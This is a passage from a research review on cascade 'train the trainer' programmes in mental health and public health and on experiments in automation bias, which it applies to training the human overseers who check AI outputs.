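The researchers asked for more recordings after the expert's phone calls had ended, on average 19 months after the training. Therapists taught by a colleague had improved more since the start than those taught by the outside expert, by 0.26 SD in adherence and 0.32 SD in competence. The two groups again did not differ in knowledge.

Most of the therapists did not take part in the follow-up, so it is not strong evidence for in-house trainers. Only 23 sent recordings, 13 from the cascade and 10 from the expert's centres. The analysis included everyone's earlier recordings and assumed that scores changed at a constant rate, so part of the cascade's later advantage is its earlier advantage counted again. The cascade group also had about five months less between their last two sets of recordings, and so less time to forget, although that difference may be due to chance.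 The follow-up gives no sign that the cascade's lead disappeared, but it can't establish much more.

### Why colleagues did better

The conditions favoured a cascade. Only one layer of trainers separated the expert from the staff. The staff were professionals, more than half with doctorates, who already knew how to run a therapy session and had to learn one more method. Their trainers had practised on real patients with feedback from an expert, whereas Ismail, the teacher in Andhra Pradesh, had nobody to help him practise.

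Therapists trained by a colleague also had their trainer in the building, so they could ask about a difficult case that week. The expert's trainees had to wait for a monthly call, and they seem to have used those calls sparingly. They reported spending an average of 10.4 hours with the expert, but the expert logged 4.3. According to Martino's review, this could matter because counsellors who only attend a workshop on motivational interviewing, a way of helping people find their own reasons to change, typically improve a little and then slip back, sometimes within two months. Those who also get feedback or coaching improve more. In one study that Martino describes, clients became more motivated only if their counsellors had received both.

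So the trial may have compared a colleague who was often available with an expert who rarely was. The two groups of therapists reported roughly similar hours of consultation, 9.0 with colleagues and 12.4 with the expert, which counts against this explanation. But self-reports are poor evidence either way, because they can be more than double what a log shows. We can't tell from the trial whether an hour with a colleague is more useful than an hour with an expert.

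The study also doesn't show that the trainers passed on all their skill, because Wilfley and colleagues compared two groups of trainees with each other, not with the trainers. The trainers had attended two workshops and treated patients under supervision, so they may have been considerably better than either group. As an invented example, suppose that a workshop with a few phone calls brings therapists to 50% of the expert's skill, while the longer preparation brings a trainer to 80%. If the trainer passes on 80% of that, colleagues reach 64%. A cascade can therefore lose a fifth of the skill when trainers teach their colleagues and still beat direct training, provided that the experts put enough work into the trainers.

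The comparison between trainees is more useful to an employer. A company with people overseeing AI in 20 offices can't permanently place an expert in each, so it has to choose between something like a visiting expert with a helpline and something like a well-prepared colleague in the same office.

### What the in-house trainers cost

Training by colleagues cost more than training by the expert, although cascades have a reputation for being cheap. Raghavan et al. put the average cost to a centre at $3,407 for each therapist taught by a colleague, 66% more than the $2,055 for each one taught by the expert. Preparing a trainer cost $8,194, and the average trainer taught only about five colleagues in the study.

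They nevertheless conclude that the cascade was cost-effective, because centres spent $353 less "to produce equivalent improvements in therapist competence". That figure comes from dividing the cost per therapist by the average gain in competence, so it is not the saving on each therapist.

| | Taught by a colleague | Taught by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per therapist | $3,407 | $2,055 |
| Average gain in competence | 0.179 points | 0.106 points |
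| Cost per point of competence | $19,033 | $19,386 |
| Cost per point of adherence | $14,813 | $10,816 |

The $353 is the difference between the two costs per point of competence, and it is less than 2% of either. No therapist gained close to a full point, so in practice a centre paid $1,352 more for a therapist who scored 0.073 points higher. Whether that was worth it depends on how much better the therapist's patients did, which the cost study did not examine. Expert training was clearly better value for adherence.

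Training by colleagues would compare better on cost if each trainer taught more people. Excluding the $8,194 spent preparing the trainer, teaching a colleague cost $1,821, which was $234 less than the expert's programme. At that rate, a trainer would have to teach 35 people to recover the cost of preparation. Eight centres also trained colleagues who were not in the study, at an average of only $894 per person, again excluding preparation. If that rate held, eight trainees would be enough. However, the study did not measure how much these extra colleagues learned, so the saving is real only if they learned as much as the others.

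The trainer also has to stay long enough to teach colleagues. About 61% of American college counselling centres lose at least one member of staff in a year. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that trainers prepare other trainers in case they leave. This is sensible, but it would add a tier of training whose quality the trial did not test.

An employer with hundreds of overseers on one site could spread the cost of a trainer over far more people than a counselling centre with five therapists could. But the trainer would have to repeat some of the preparation whenever the AI system changed, and if they had taught only a few people by then, the employer would not have recovered the cost of the trainer.

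### Motivational interviewing in addiction clinics

Not every trial has matched the counselling-centre result. Martino and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of teaching motivational interviewing to 92 clinicians in 12 addiction programmes. One group studied the materials alone. The other two had workshops and three monthly supervision sessions, one group with an expert and the other with a trained colleague.

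*Protocol for a statewide randomized controlled trial to compare three training models* (Herschell, Kolko and colleagues, 2015) summarises the trial's results. Clinicians taught by experts and those taught by colleagues differed little in recorded sessions with clients. In role-plays, the experts' trainees improved more at first, but the groups were level 12 weeks later. The trial split only 12 programmes into three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

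Assessors rated the in-house trainers as less skilful than the experts at covering the material. The trainers also had to fit the teaching around their existing work. The cascade therefore seems to have produced about the same results with weaker teaching, which is encouraging, though in the counselling centres it did better than expert training.

A separate cost analysis was less favourable to the cascade. It compared the options according to how much an employer would pay for one more clinician who met a performance standard after 12 weeks. Self-study was most likely to be the best value if the employer would pay less than about $2,870, and expert training if it would pay more, so in-house training was never the most likely best value. Together with the figures from the counselling centres, this gives little support for choosing a cascade to save money, at least when each trainer teaches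 only a few people.

### How much support the trainers need

If a cascade works because its trainers are prepared, organisers need to know how much preparation is enough. In *Implementation fidelity, student outcomes, and cost-effectiveness of train-the-trainer strategies*, Eiraldi, Lawson and colleagues (2024) tested two levels of support for supervisors in 22 urban schools. The 29 supervisors coached 33 therapists from their own agencies, who ran group therapy for anxious children. All the supervisors took an eight-hour course, and those given more support also had ten weekly video calls with outside consultants about how to supervise.

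The consultants taught the introductory workshop to the therapists in both groups, so only the coaching was delivered by cascade. Raters scored videos of the therapy sessions.

| | Basic support | Enhanced support |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed content covered | 89% | 94% |
| Engaging the children (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| Organised teaching (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.54 |
| Staff cost per therapy group | $1,002 | $1,431 |

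Only the difference in cost was statistically significant. The children's anxiety fell slightly in both groups, and Eiraldi, Lawson and colleagues concluded that basic support was sufficient. The evidence for this is weak. All three fidelity scores were higher with enhanced support, and the difference in the content covered was five points. The pandemic closed the schools and cut the trial short, leaving it with a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

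Both groups also did better on adherence than on competence. They comfortably exceeded the researchers' target of covering 80% of the content, but fell short of the target score of 4 for organised teaching.

A later trial gives more reason to keep the experts involved. In *Implementation and student outcomes of an implementation strategy for the sustainability*, Eiraldi, Comly and colleagues (2026) studied 40 school staff who ran similar groups with coaches from the school district. Only some of the staff had coaches who could consult outside experts. The researchers first reduced the support and then withdrew it. Staff whose coaches had expert help engaged children better while support was reduced, and were warmer, clearer and better organised after it ended. They covered no more of the prescribed content than the other staff. There were only two coaches, so the results may depend heavily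 on those two people.

If this pattern held for AI overseers and the experts left after the launch, the overseers might keep completing every step of the checking procedure while becoming worse at spotting errors.

### Pennsylvania and California

Herschell and colleagues ran the largest American comparison by number of clinics, randomising 50 clinics in Pennsylvania by county. The clinicians were learning parent–child interaction therapy, in which a therapist coaches parents while they play with their child. The trial compared a cascade, an online course and a "learning collaborative", in which teams from several clinics met to solve problems together.

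Experts directly taught most of the clinicians in the cascade group. Two clinicians from each clinic had 40 hours of initial training, 16 more hours with real cases and a year of consultation, and an expert reviewed at least four of their recordings. They began to train colleagues, the "second generation", only after that year. By September 2015 the trial had enrolled 100 clinicians for direct training and 26 second-generation clinicians. A good result for the cascade group as a whole would therefore reflect the effect of intensive expert training more than the effect of training by colleagues. The researchers expected the second generation to improve less than the clinicians who taught them.

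Eiraldi, Lawson and colleagues report that the cascade reached a larger share of eligible clients than either alternative did. But Harvey, Agnew and colleagues (2025), in *A randomized trial of adapted versus standard versions the transdiagnostic intervention*, cite a study of a cascade in the same therapy in which clinicians taught by colleagues knew less about the treatment and were less satisfied with their training than those taught by experts. This suggests that something was lost when colleagues did the teaching, though lower knowledge does not prove lower skill, since the two did not go together in the counselling centres.

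Harvey and colleagues' own trial also measured patient outcomes. University experts trained staff at community mental health centres in eight Californian counties to treat sleep problems in people with serious mental illness. Twenty-nine of those staff then became trainers and taught the 53 second-generation providers in the study. The researchers randomly assigned 143 patients to start treatment with these providers immediately or to continue usual care and start later.

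On a standard scale of sleep disturbance, the treated patients' average fell from 62.7 to 54.7, while the average for patients still waiting for treatment fell from 62.1 to 61.1, a difference of 0.90 SD. Psychiatric symptoms and everyday functioning also improved, by about half an SD more than under usual care.

The trial is good evidence that colleagues passed on a useful skill. It can't show how much of the skill was lost in the process, because it had no group of patients treated by expert-trained providers and reported no fidelity scores. Patients rated their own sleep and knew whether they had been treated yet. Most of the trained second-generation staff declined to take part, so those who did may have been unusually keen.

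The skill was also relatively easy to teach. Nearly all the providers learned a shortened version of the treatment, consisting of four 20-minute sessions, in a course that took about four hours. A university facilitator attended the first course each local trainer taught, mainly to help with the video software, and the expert remained available to give the trainers individual advice. Harvey and colleagues call these arrangements departures from an ideal cascade, but the counselling centres also kept their expert available to trainers, and their cascade did well.

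### The early reports of watering down

The belief that cascades dilute skill in mental health care rests partly on three early studies, which Herschell and colleagues describe as finding a "watering down" effect between supervisors and their staff. Two used single-subject designs, which follow a few individuals and compare each person's performance before and after training. The third compared groups that were not randomly assigned.

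Single-subject studies can show convincingly that a particular person changed, but a handful of supervisors and staff may not be typical. The lack of random assignment also makes it hard to attribute the gap to the handover, because supervisors usually have more experience and education than their staff and would probably have learned more from the same expert. To test whether the cascade caused the gap, researchers would have needed the expert to teach a similar group of staff directly, as in the counselling-centre trial.

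This older work still deserves some weight, because it may have involved a different kind of learner. Harvey and colleagues cite a 1990 evaluation of "pyramid" training in group homes for adults with severe disabilities, where staff at the lower level acquired less skill. Many future AI overseers will be more like these care staff than like therapists with doctorates.

### Whether fidelity has to fall

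The newer trials refute the claim that people who learn from colleagues will inevitably be less competent than people who learn from experts. In the counselling centres they were more competent, and in the addiction programmes the two groups were about equal after 12 weeks. A stricter version of the claim, that trainees always know less than their own trainer, remains open. Sadki's formula for the decline across tiers depends on that version, but an organiser who can prepare trainers thoroughly may not need to worry much about it for a single handover.

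None of these trials measured skill in a third tier, so they can't show whether it would level off or keep declining over a longer chain. Norway's programme is still the better evidence on that.

The therapists were also well qualified. Almost all of those in the school trials had master's degrees, and Pennsylvania required at least that. California admitted case managers and nurses, but taught most of them a very short treatment. A claims clerk who becomes an overseer may know the claims thoroughly but never have had to criticise another person's reasoning, or teach anyone else to do so.

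Trainers can also observe less of an overseer's skill than of a therapist's. Much of a therapist's skill is audible, so a recording captures most of what a rater needs. An overseer works mostly in silence, and an approval would look the same in the system's log whether they had compared every claim with its source or read only the first line. A screen recording would show which documents the overseer opened, which measures adherence, but not what they noticed in them.

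Self-assessment would not fill the gap. Martino reports that counsellors who are learning a new method often overestimate their ability. Local supervisors trained to use a rating scale did better. Because they heard the sessions, they could count how often a counsellor used each technique, and their ratings were only slightly more generous than those of independent observers. A trainer of AI overseers would have no comparable sessions to hear, but a test with known errors would provide an objective score, which therapists' trainers don't have.

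## Health courses in Scotland and England that rely on staff to train colleagues

Only 25 of 97 trainers in a Scottish suicide-prevention programme went on to teach their colleagues, according to Gask and colleagues, whereas all 12 in-house trainers in the American counselling centres did. When so few trainers teach, even a good course can leave most of a workforce untrained.

### Scotland's suicide-prevention course

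Choose Life was a Scottish government programme to reduce Scotland's suicide rate, which was higher than elsewhere in the United Kingdom. One of its courses, Skills Training on Risk Management, teaches clinical staff to assess suicidal patients and help them stay safe. Participants act out consultations on video and then discuss the recordings. Health boards, which run the National Health Service (NHS) in each part of Scotland, helped to choose the trainers. The trainers spent two days taking the course and two more learning to teach it, and were then meant to train colleagues.

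Between 2008 and 2011, the 25 trainers who taught reached 1,155 staff, or about 46 each. If the other 72 had matched them, the total would have been about 4,480. That estimate is probably too high, because the keenest trainers presumably taught the most, and some of the 72 may have qualified too late to run a course before the project ended. Eighteen of the 148 sessions covered only two of the four modules.

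Gask and colleagues interviewed 19 trainers, 30 course participants and 11 managers about what had helped and hindered the training. Some trainers had never wanted the role. One took it on because a manager knew they could teach, although their diary was already full of other courses. Time was another obstacle. A few trainers had part-time posts for this work, but others depended on a manager's goodwill to release them. A staff shortage on a ward could disrupt a session at the last minute, and one venue was "a cupboard in an office".

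Trainers also needed the confidence to make colleagues take part in filming, which many disliked. Some hospital consultants left after half a day to avoid it. Trainers did not have to work in pairs or ring the senior trainer for advice, but those who did found ways to handle this, such as warning people beforehand that they would get no certificate without taking part in the filming. Staff turnover may also have mattered. Gask and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which it made cascades hard to sustain, but they did not count how many of the 72 had changed jobs.

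The NHS in Scotland had to train half of its key frontline staff in suicide prevention by 2010. This national target helped for a while, because it effectively made courses compulsory and let people attend during working hours. Towards the end of the project these arrangements were changing, and trainers worried that colleagues would not come on their days off. The target also led the boards to monitor mostly attendance, and Gask and colleagues found little sign that any board had evaluated the quality of the teaching or its effect on patients.

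We can't tell from the interviews which obstacle mattered most, because the study did not systematically compare the trainers who taught with those who didn't. The researchers had also helped to develop and spread the course, and some boards did not fully take part, so the actual results may be worse than reported.

### Making Every Contact Count

In England, Making Every Contact Count encourages staff who deal with the public to use everyday appointments for brief conversations about health topics such as smoking, diet or exercise. Many regions spread the training by cascade. In *Mixed Methods Evaluation of the “Train the Trainer” Model*, Nichol, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had taken the trainers' course in the North East and North Cumbria. Only 4.4% reported passing on the core course, though this figure may leave out people who used the material in other ways, such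 as in staff inductions.

The trainers' course improved people's knowledge but not their confidence or motivation to teach. Confidence and motivation predicted whether they intended to teach, but knowledge did not, so the course improved the factor that seems to have mattered least for keeping the cascade going.

Interviews with 21 people in the same region, reported in *Exploring the ‘train the trainer’ model for delivering Making Every Contact Count*, help to explain the low figure. Many people on the trainers' course had not realised that it was meant to prepare them to teach, and only wanted to learn about the method. The trainers' course was easier to get onto than the ordinary one. At one event, people who had never heard of Making Every Contact Count took the core course and began learning to teach it half an hour later. Managers encouraged staff to attend but often gave them no time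 to teach and no one to teach. The slides contained a lot of public health statistics, and one trainee "froze" on seeing them. Others forgot the material before they could use it.

People who adapted the course felt it was theirs and were more willing to teach it. Others were afraid to change anything in case they lowered its quality. Hayes's welcome for reinterpretation conflicts with the wartime scripts in the same way, but the drawback here is different, because a trainer who feels uncomfortable with a script may not teach at all.

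The results look far more encouraging in *Assessing fidelity of design and training of Making Every Contact Count* (Kemp, Aquino and colleagues, 2024), which examined recordings from a mental health trust in northern England. The course materials included 18 techniques for changing behaviour, such as demonstrating a conversation or making an action plan, and the trainers used all 18, giving a fidelity score of 100%.

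The score comes from two online sessions, one for future trainers and one for staff, and the trust's own specialists ran both. Kemp and colleagues did not examine any session taught by someone from the cascade, which they recommend as the next step. A region could therefore have a perfect fidelity score even if almost none of its new trainers taught anyone. They also recorded whether the trainer used each technique, not how well, so the score measures adherence rather than competence.

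### Whether staff changed what they did

A related programme, Making Every Contact Count for Mental Health, gave its trainers much more support. *MECC for Mental Health* (Araujo, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Royal Society for Public Health (RSPH) recruited local trainers for their skills and offered £400 towards the cost of their time. Each had to discuss a teaching plan with a lead trainer before the first session, and most taught in pairs. Of 60 local trainers, 54 later taught. RSPH's *Making Every Contact Count for Mental Health across the North* reports that 67 of 100 trainers in an earlier phase had taught by May 2022.

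| Programme | Trainers prepared | Share who taught | Staff reached | Staff reached per trainer prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Life, 2008–11 | 97 | 26% | 1,155 | 12 |
| Mental Health, 2021–22 | 100 | 67% | 1,086 | 11 |
| Mental Health, 2023–24 | 60 | 90% | 362 | 6 |

The programme with the fewest active trainers reached the most staff for each trainer it prepared. The comparison is rough, since Choose Life ran for longer and some later mental health sessions went unreported. Still, it shows that the share of trainers who teach can also be a misleading measure, because preventing drop-out achieves little if each trainer runs only one small course.

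The evidence that the mental health courses changed what staff did is weak. Before the 2023–24 course, staff estimated that they discussed mental health with 40% of the people who would benefit, and about three months afterwards they estimated 44%. The share they referred for further support was 20% both times. Straight after the course, staff expected to have more of these conversations, but by the follow-up their expectations had returned to their original level. Only about 100 people answered the later questions, compared with nearly 400 at the start. RSPH reports a statistically significant increase in conversations in the earlier phase, but that finding also relied on participants' own reports.

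Trainees rated their trainers highly, with between 86% and 93% agreeing that the trainer had shown each of 11 good teaching habits, such as encouraging reflection. These ratings alone would have given an organiser little reason to expect such a small change at work.

### Good courses with missing trainers

A self-management course for stroke survivors in England was taught largely as planned, even though about a quarter of the people trained to run it dropped out. *Implementing a new model of primary care for stroke survivors* (Aquino, Turner and colleagues, 2025) followed 23 trainees, whose training covered 87.5% of its planned content. Six then dropped out, three before running any course and three after running one. Members of the research team stepped in to teach, which an ordinary employer could not count on. Observers found that the patients' sessions also followed the plan closely,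 at 86.4%, but only 139 of the 420 patients invited took part.

The trial found no effect on patients' health. Aquino and colleagues doubt that poor fidelity was the reason, and note that several patients had recovered well or were years past their stroke and did not find the programme relevant. A course delivered as designed can still fail if its content doesn't meet the learners' needs.

The same programme shows why organisers shouldn't rely on staff's reports of their own work. Nurses and other staff learned to carry out a structured review with each stroke patient. Average fidelity was 83.1% based on what staff told researchers by phone, but 68.6% based on recordings. The gap was wider for some tasks. Staff almost always said they had explained a new contact service to the patient, but fidelity on this task was about 60% in the recordings. The calls and recordings did not cover exactly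 the same reviews, so inaccurate self-reports may not explain the whole difference.

### Portuguese teachers trained by their peers

A cascade in Portugal seems to have taught its second tier of trainees something. *WhySchool project* (Moreira, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a course on adolescent mental health in 72 schools. Mental health professionals taught 195 teachers for 16 hours, and these teachers then taught 593 colleagues for eight hours. The colleagues improved significantly on all four measures: knowledge, stigma about depression, willingness to seek help for themselves, and confidence in identifying or referring students who might need support.

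Among all participants, including health staff taught directly by the professionals, knowledge rose by 1.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.87. Teachers trained by the professionals gained the most knowledge, but they also had twice as many hours of training, so the difference cannot be attributed to who taught them.

Moreira and colleagues credit the structured materials and the experts' supervision and continuing support of the first-tier teachers. That is plausible, but every school had this support, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. The study also had no comparison group, and the final questionnaires were given only one or two weeks after the course.

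More importantly for AI oversight, nobody tested whether the teachers recognised more students in difficulty or referred the right ones. A more confident teacher might notice a depressed student sooner, or might feel surer of a mistaken judgement. Similarly, an overseer might become more confident because they have learned to find errors, or because a short course has convinced them that the reports they approve are sound.

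### How drop-out multiplies

Suppose a company wants to train 2,000 AI overseers. Experts train 40 lead trainers, each lead trainer trains ten local trainers, and each local trainer teaches five overseers. Assume every course is excellent and its overseers catch 60% of errors, while untrained overseers catch 30%.

If 80% of trainers at each tier go on to teach, 32 lead trainers prepare 320 local trainers, of whom 256 teach 1,280 overseers. That is 64% of the number the company planned to reach (0.8 × 0.8), a shortfall of 36%. Another tier of trainers with the same drop-out would reduce the total to 51% of the plan. Sadki's formula uses the same multiplication, but for the loss of skill rather than the loss of people.

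| Trainers who go on to teach | Trainers certified | Overseers trained | Average hit rate of all 2,000 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 440 | 2,000 | 60% |
| 80% | 360 | 1,280 | 49% |
| 50% | 240 | 500 | 38% |
| 25% | 140 | 125 | 32% |

The last row uses roughly the Scottish rate. At that rate, the company would have more certified trainers than trained overseers, and its workforce would catch barely more errors than before. Anyone who tested only the 125 people on the courses would still find a hit rate of 60%.

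The remaining trainers could make up the shortfall by teaching more people. In the last row, each of the 25 active local trainers would have to teach 80 overseers instead of five. They might manage that with a one-day course, but hardly with months of coaching.

### Counting overseers instead of trainers

An employer can avoid this mistake by listing everyone who checks AI outputs, including recent recruits, and recording who has passed a test on known errors. Anyone who has not taken the test counts as untrained, whether they missed the course or their trainer never ran one. The number of certified trainers is useful for planning, but it does not measure the skill of the people who approve the outputs.

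The interview study of Making Every Contact Count argues that organisers should judge a cascade by the quality of its teaching, because a focus on numbers encourages them to fill courses with people who will never use the training. This is a good objection to counting attendance, as the Scottish boards did. It applies less to counting people who have passed a test, as long as the trainers cannot make the test easier to improve their own results.

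Preventing drop-out has to begin before the trainers' course. Nichol and colleagues recommend choosing people who have taught before, already know the subject and have support from managers and colleagues. An employer could also refuse a place to anyone whose manager has not agreed dates and hours for the teaching, much as Norwegian agencies had to guarantee trainees' time in writing. After the course, organisers should check within weeks which trainers have taught nobody and reassign their learners. Checking early is especially important with AI because the course content goes out of date so quickly.

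## Experiments on training people to catch wrong AI advice

The calculation for 2,000 overseers assumed that a good course raises the share of errors a person catches from 30% to 60%. A cascade can spread this improvement only if the experts' course produces it in the first tier. In the experiments so far, doctors who had taken a general course on AI still followed wrong advice. Practice on a system's actual failures helped more, but mainly against the type of failure people had practised on.

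### Doctors who had completed an AI course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically. That is longer than the 15-hour initial course in the earlier estimate for AI overseers.

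Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations and use their normal reference sources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
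| Correct main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Both differences were statistically significant. They also understate the harm, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the three cases with sound advice, they got the main diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases where the advice contained errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was presumably steeper among those who read the wrong advice.

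The trial shows that the course was not enough to protect the doctors. Every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done just as well as the trained ones, or they might have been right in only 40% of the cases with errors, which would mean the course had prevented a lot of harm.

An earlier Pakistani trial also did not measure whether doctors notice when a chatbot is wrong. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the researchers trained all 60 doctors before the experiment began. In what appear to be the trial's results, reported by LUMS, a university in Pakistan, doctors who used GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with conventional resources. Trained doctors can therefore gain a great deal from a chatbot, but the trial measured productive use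 of AI, which Velasco and colleagues say most company courses already teach.

### Knowing about AI and knowing the subject

A group with more AI education resisted wrong advice better in a military experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were about the same age and had attended university. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings and tail. They then received advice that they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

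Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were about 8% and 18%.

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but the comparison can't prove that this teaching caused the gap. People were not assigned to West Point at random. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also far better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, which is close to guessing. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores and AI background. But in that analysis, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. If West Point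 caused the gap, the reason may be its general training in making decisions.

Cadets might also be more stubborn, since they changed their answers less often whatever the advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, which would count against this explanation. However, they seem to have counted people who already had the right answer as rejecting correct advice, because the number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. These rates are therefore a poor measure of false alarms.

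Knowledge of the subject seems to offer some protection. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring, sometimes guided by an AI system's label. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 75.5%, but the difference was no longer significant when the AI gave written reasoning for its suggestion. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

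A much larger experiment shows why subject knowledge matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of the planted typing errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. In one table the AI's figure was right, but only someone who knew two ways of accounting for electricity could tell, and just 21% of participants accepted it.

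Ignorance of the rules therefore caused both misses and false alarms, and a course on how language models work would not have fixed either. An employer choosing people for the first tier of an AI cascade has good reason to prefer those who know the work they will check to those whose only qualification is enthusiasm for AI.

Wrong AI advice misleads experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. A sales demonstration in which an AI product gets everything right could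 have the same effect on new overseers.

### Practising on the system's failures

In failure-exposure training, learners experience the system's mistakes during practice instead of only being told that it makes them. Researchers in Berlin developed the method in the 2000s for operators of automated machinery. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair.

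The students first spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. The experimenters then introduced the aid, warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and missed two of ten faults for the rest. After each practice unit, the experimenters gave this second group feedback on how well they had detected faults. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and misdiagnosed another.

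Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010) used a similar simulation with 88 students, who had also heard a warning. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of their working session. It then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before another wrong one.

| Share of students who made the error | Warning only | Warning and earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
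| Bahner: overlooked first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Bahner: overlooked second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Bahner: followed wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |
| Reichenbach: followed wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | 27% | 0% |
| Reichenbach: followed wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones | 14% | 9% |

The warning alone did little to help students notice the first fault the aid missed. After that first miss, students who had only been warned did almost as well as the trained ones. The advantage of exposing students to the aid's misses in training is that they see their first one before they work on a real case.

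Practice on missed faults did not help students question a wrong diagnosis. In a 2006 experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. Overseers therefore need practice with both kinds of error. A claims clerk who has practised only on wrong refusals may learn to question refusals but still never check the files that the AI passed.

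The benefit may also fade. In the later experiment, an earlier failure made a clear difference after five correct diagnoses, but after twenty the two groups differed by only one student (three of 22 against two of 22). These numbers are far too small to show that the effect wears off, but fading would matter because an overseer might see hundreds of correct outputs between errors. An employer could repeat the experience by planting errors in normal work, as airports do with images for X-ray screeners (covered in a later section).

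Reichenbach and colleagues found that of the 11 students who accepted the aid's final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings needed to disprove it. A screen recording would have shown these five making all the necessary checks, but four of them seemed to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in.

These experiments were small laboratory studies that tested students within hours of the failure they had experienced. They also did not measure how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. This could be a real problem, because trust in the aid fell sharply after a failure and recovered slowly. An older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is too pessimistic if it means that training has no effect, but about 74% of the students in the 2008 experiment still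 followed the wrong diagnosis.

A more recent test found no benefit from early failures. Each person checked ten AI figures, and Beck and colleagues randomly made the first three either all correct or all wrong. This made no significant difference to how well people judged the remaining seven. People who started with three wrong figures rejected slightly more correct ones afterwards, but that could be due to chance. With 2,784 participants, the experiment would probably have detected an effect anywhere near as large as the ones in Berlin.

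Feedback is the most likely explanation. The Berlin students either heard how many faults they had missed or saw the system stay broken after a wrong repair. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback on the first three figures, so a person who had accepted all three would have had no reason to distrust the fourth. The tasks also differed, and everyone in the newer experiment had already seen one wrong example in the tutorial. But if feedback matters most, an exercise with flawed AI reports would be wasted unless the cascade trainer knew exactly what was wrong with them.

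### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Trainers often tell people to check an AI system's sources. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues' *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors did this for every answer and sometimes ended up with worse answers of their own. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and its cited sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own.

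The AI's advice raised doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with it. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they responded to the advice depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported it.

| | Saw a supporting source | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
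| Doctor right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources was sensible, since the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors saw support for its answers and on 66% of the others. The minority of wrong answers that had a plausible source caused the trouble. A doctor who follows a rule like "reject anything without a source" will catch the easier errors but may become more confident in the harder ones.

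The fall from 92% to 35% does not prove that the sources changed the doctors' minds, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources and relied on each doctor's own rating of them. A doctor who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to rate its sources as supportive. The groups were also small, and the study did not test any training. Still, it suggests that a practice set could usefully include wrong answers whose sources look right until someone reads them closely.

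### Judging before seeing the advice

The dermatologists had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor still gave up the right answer 17 times. This happened even though answering first seems likely to protect independent judgement, because someone who has worked through a case has their own reasons to weigh against the advice.

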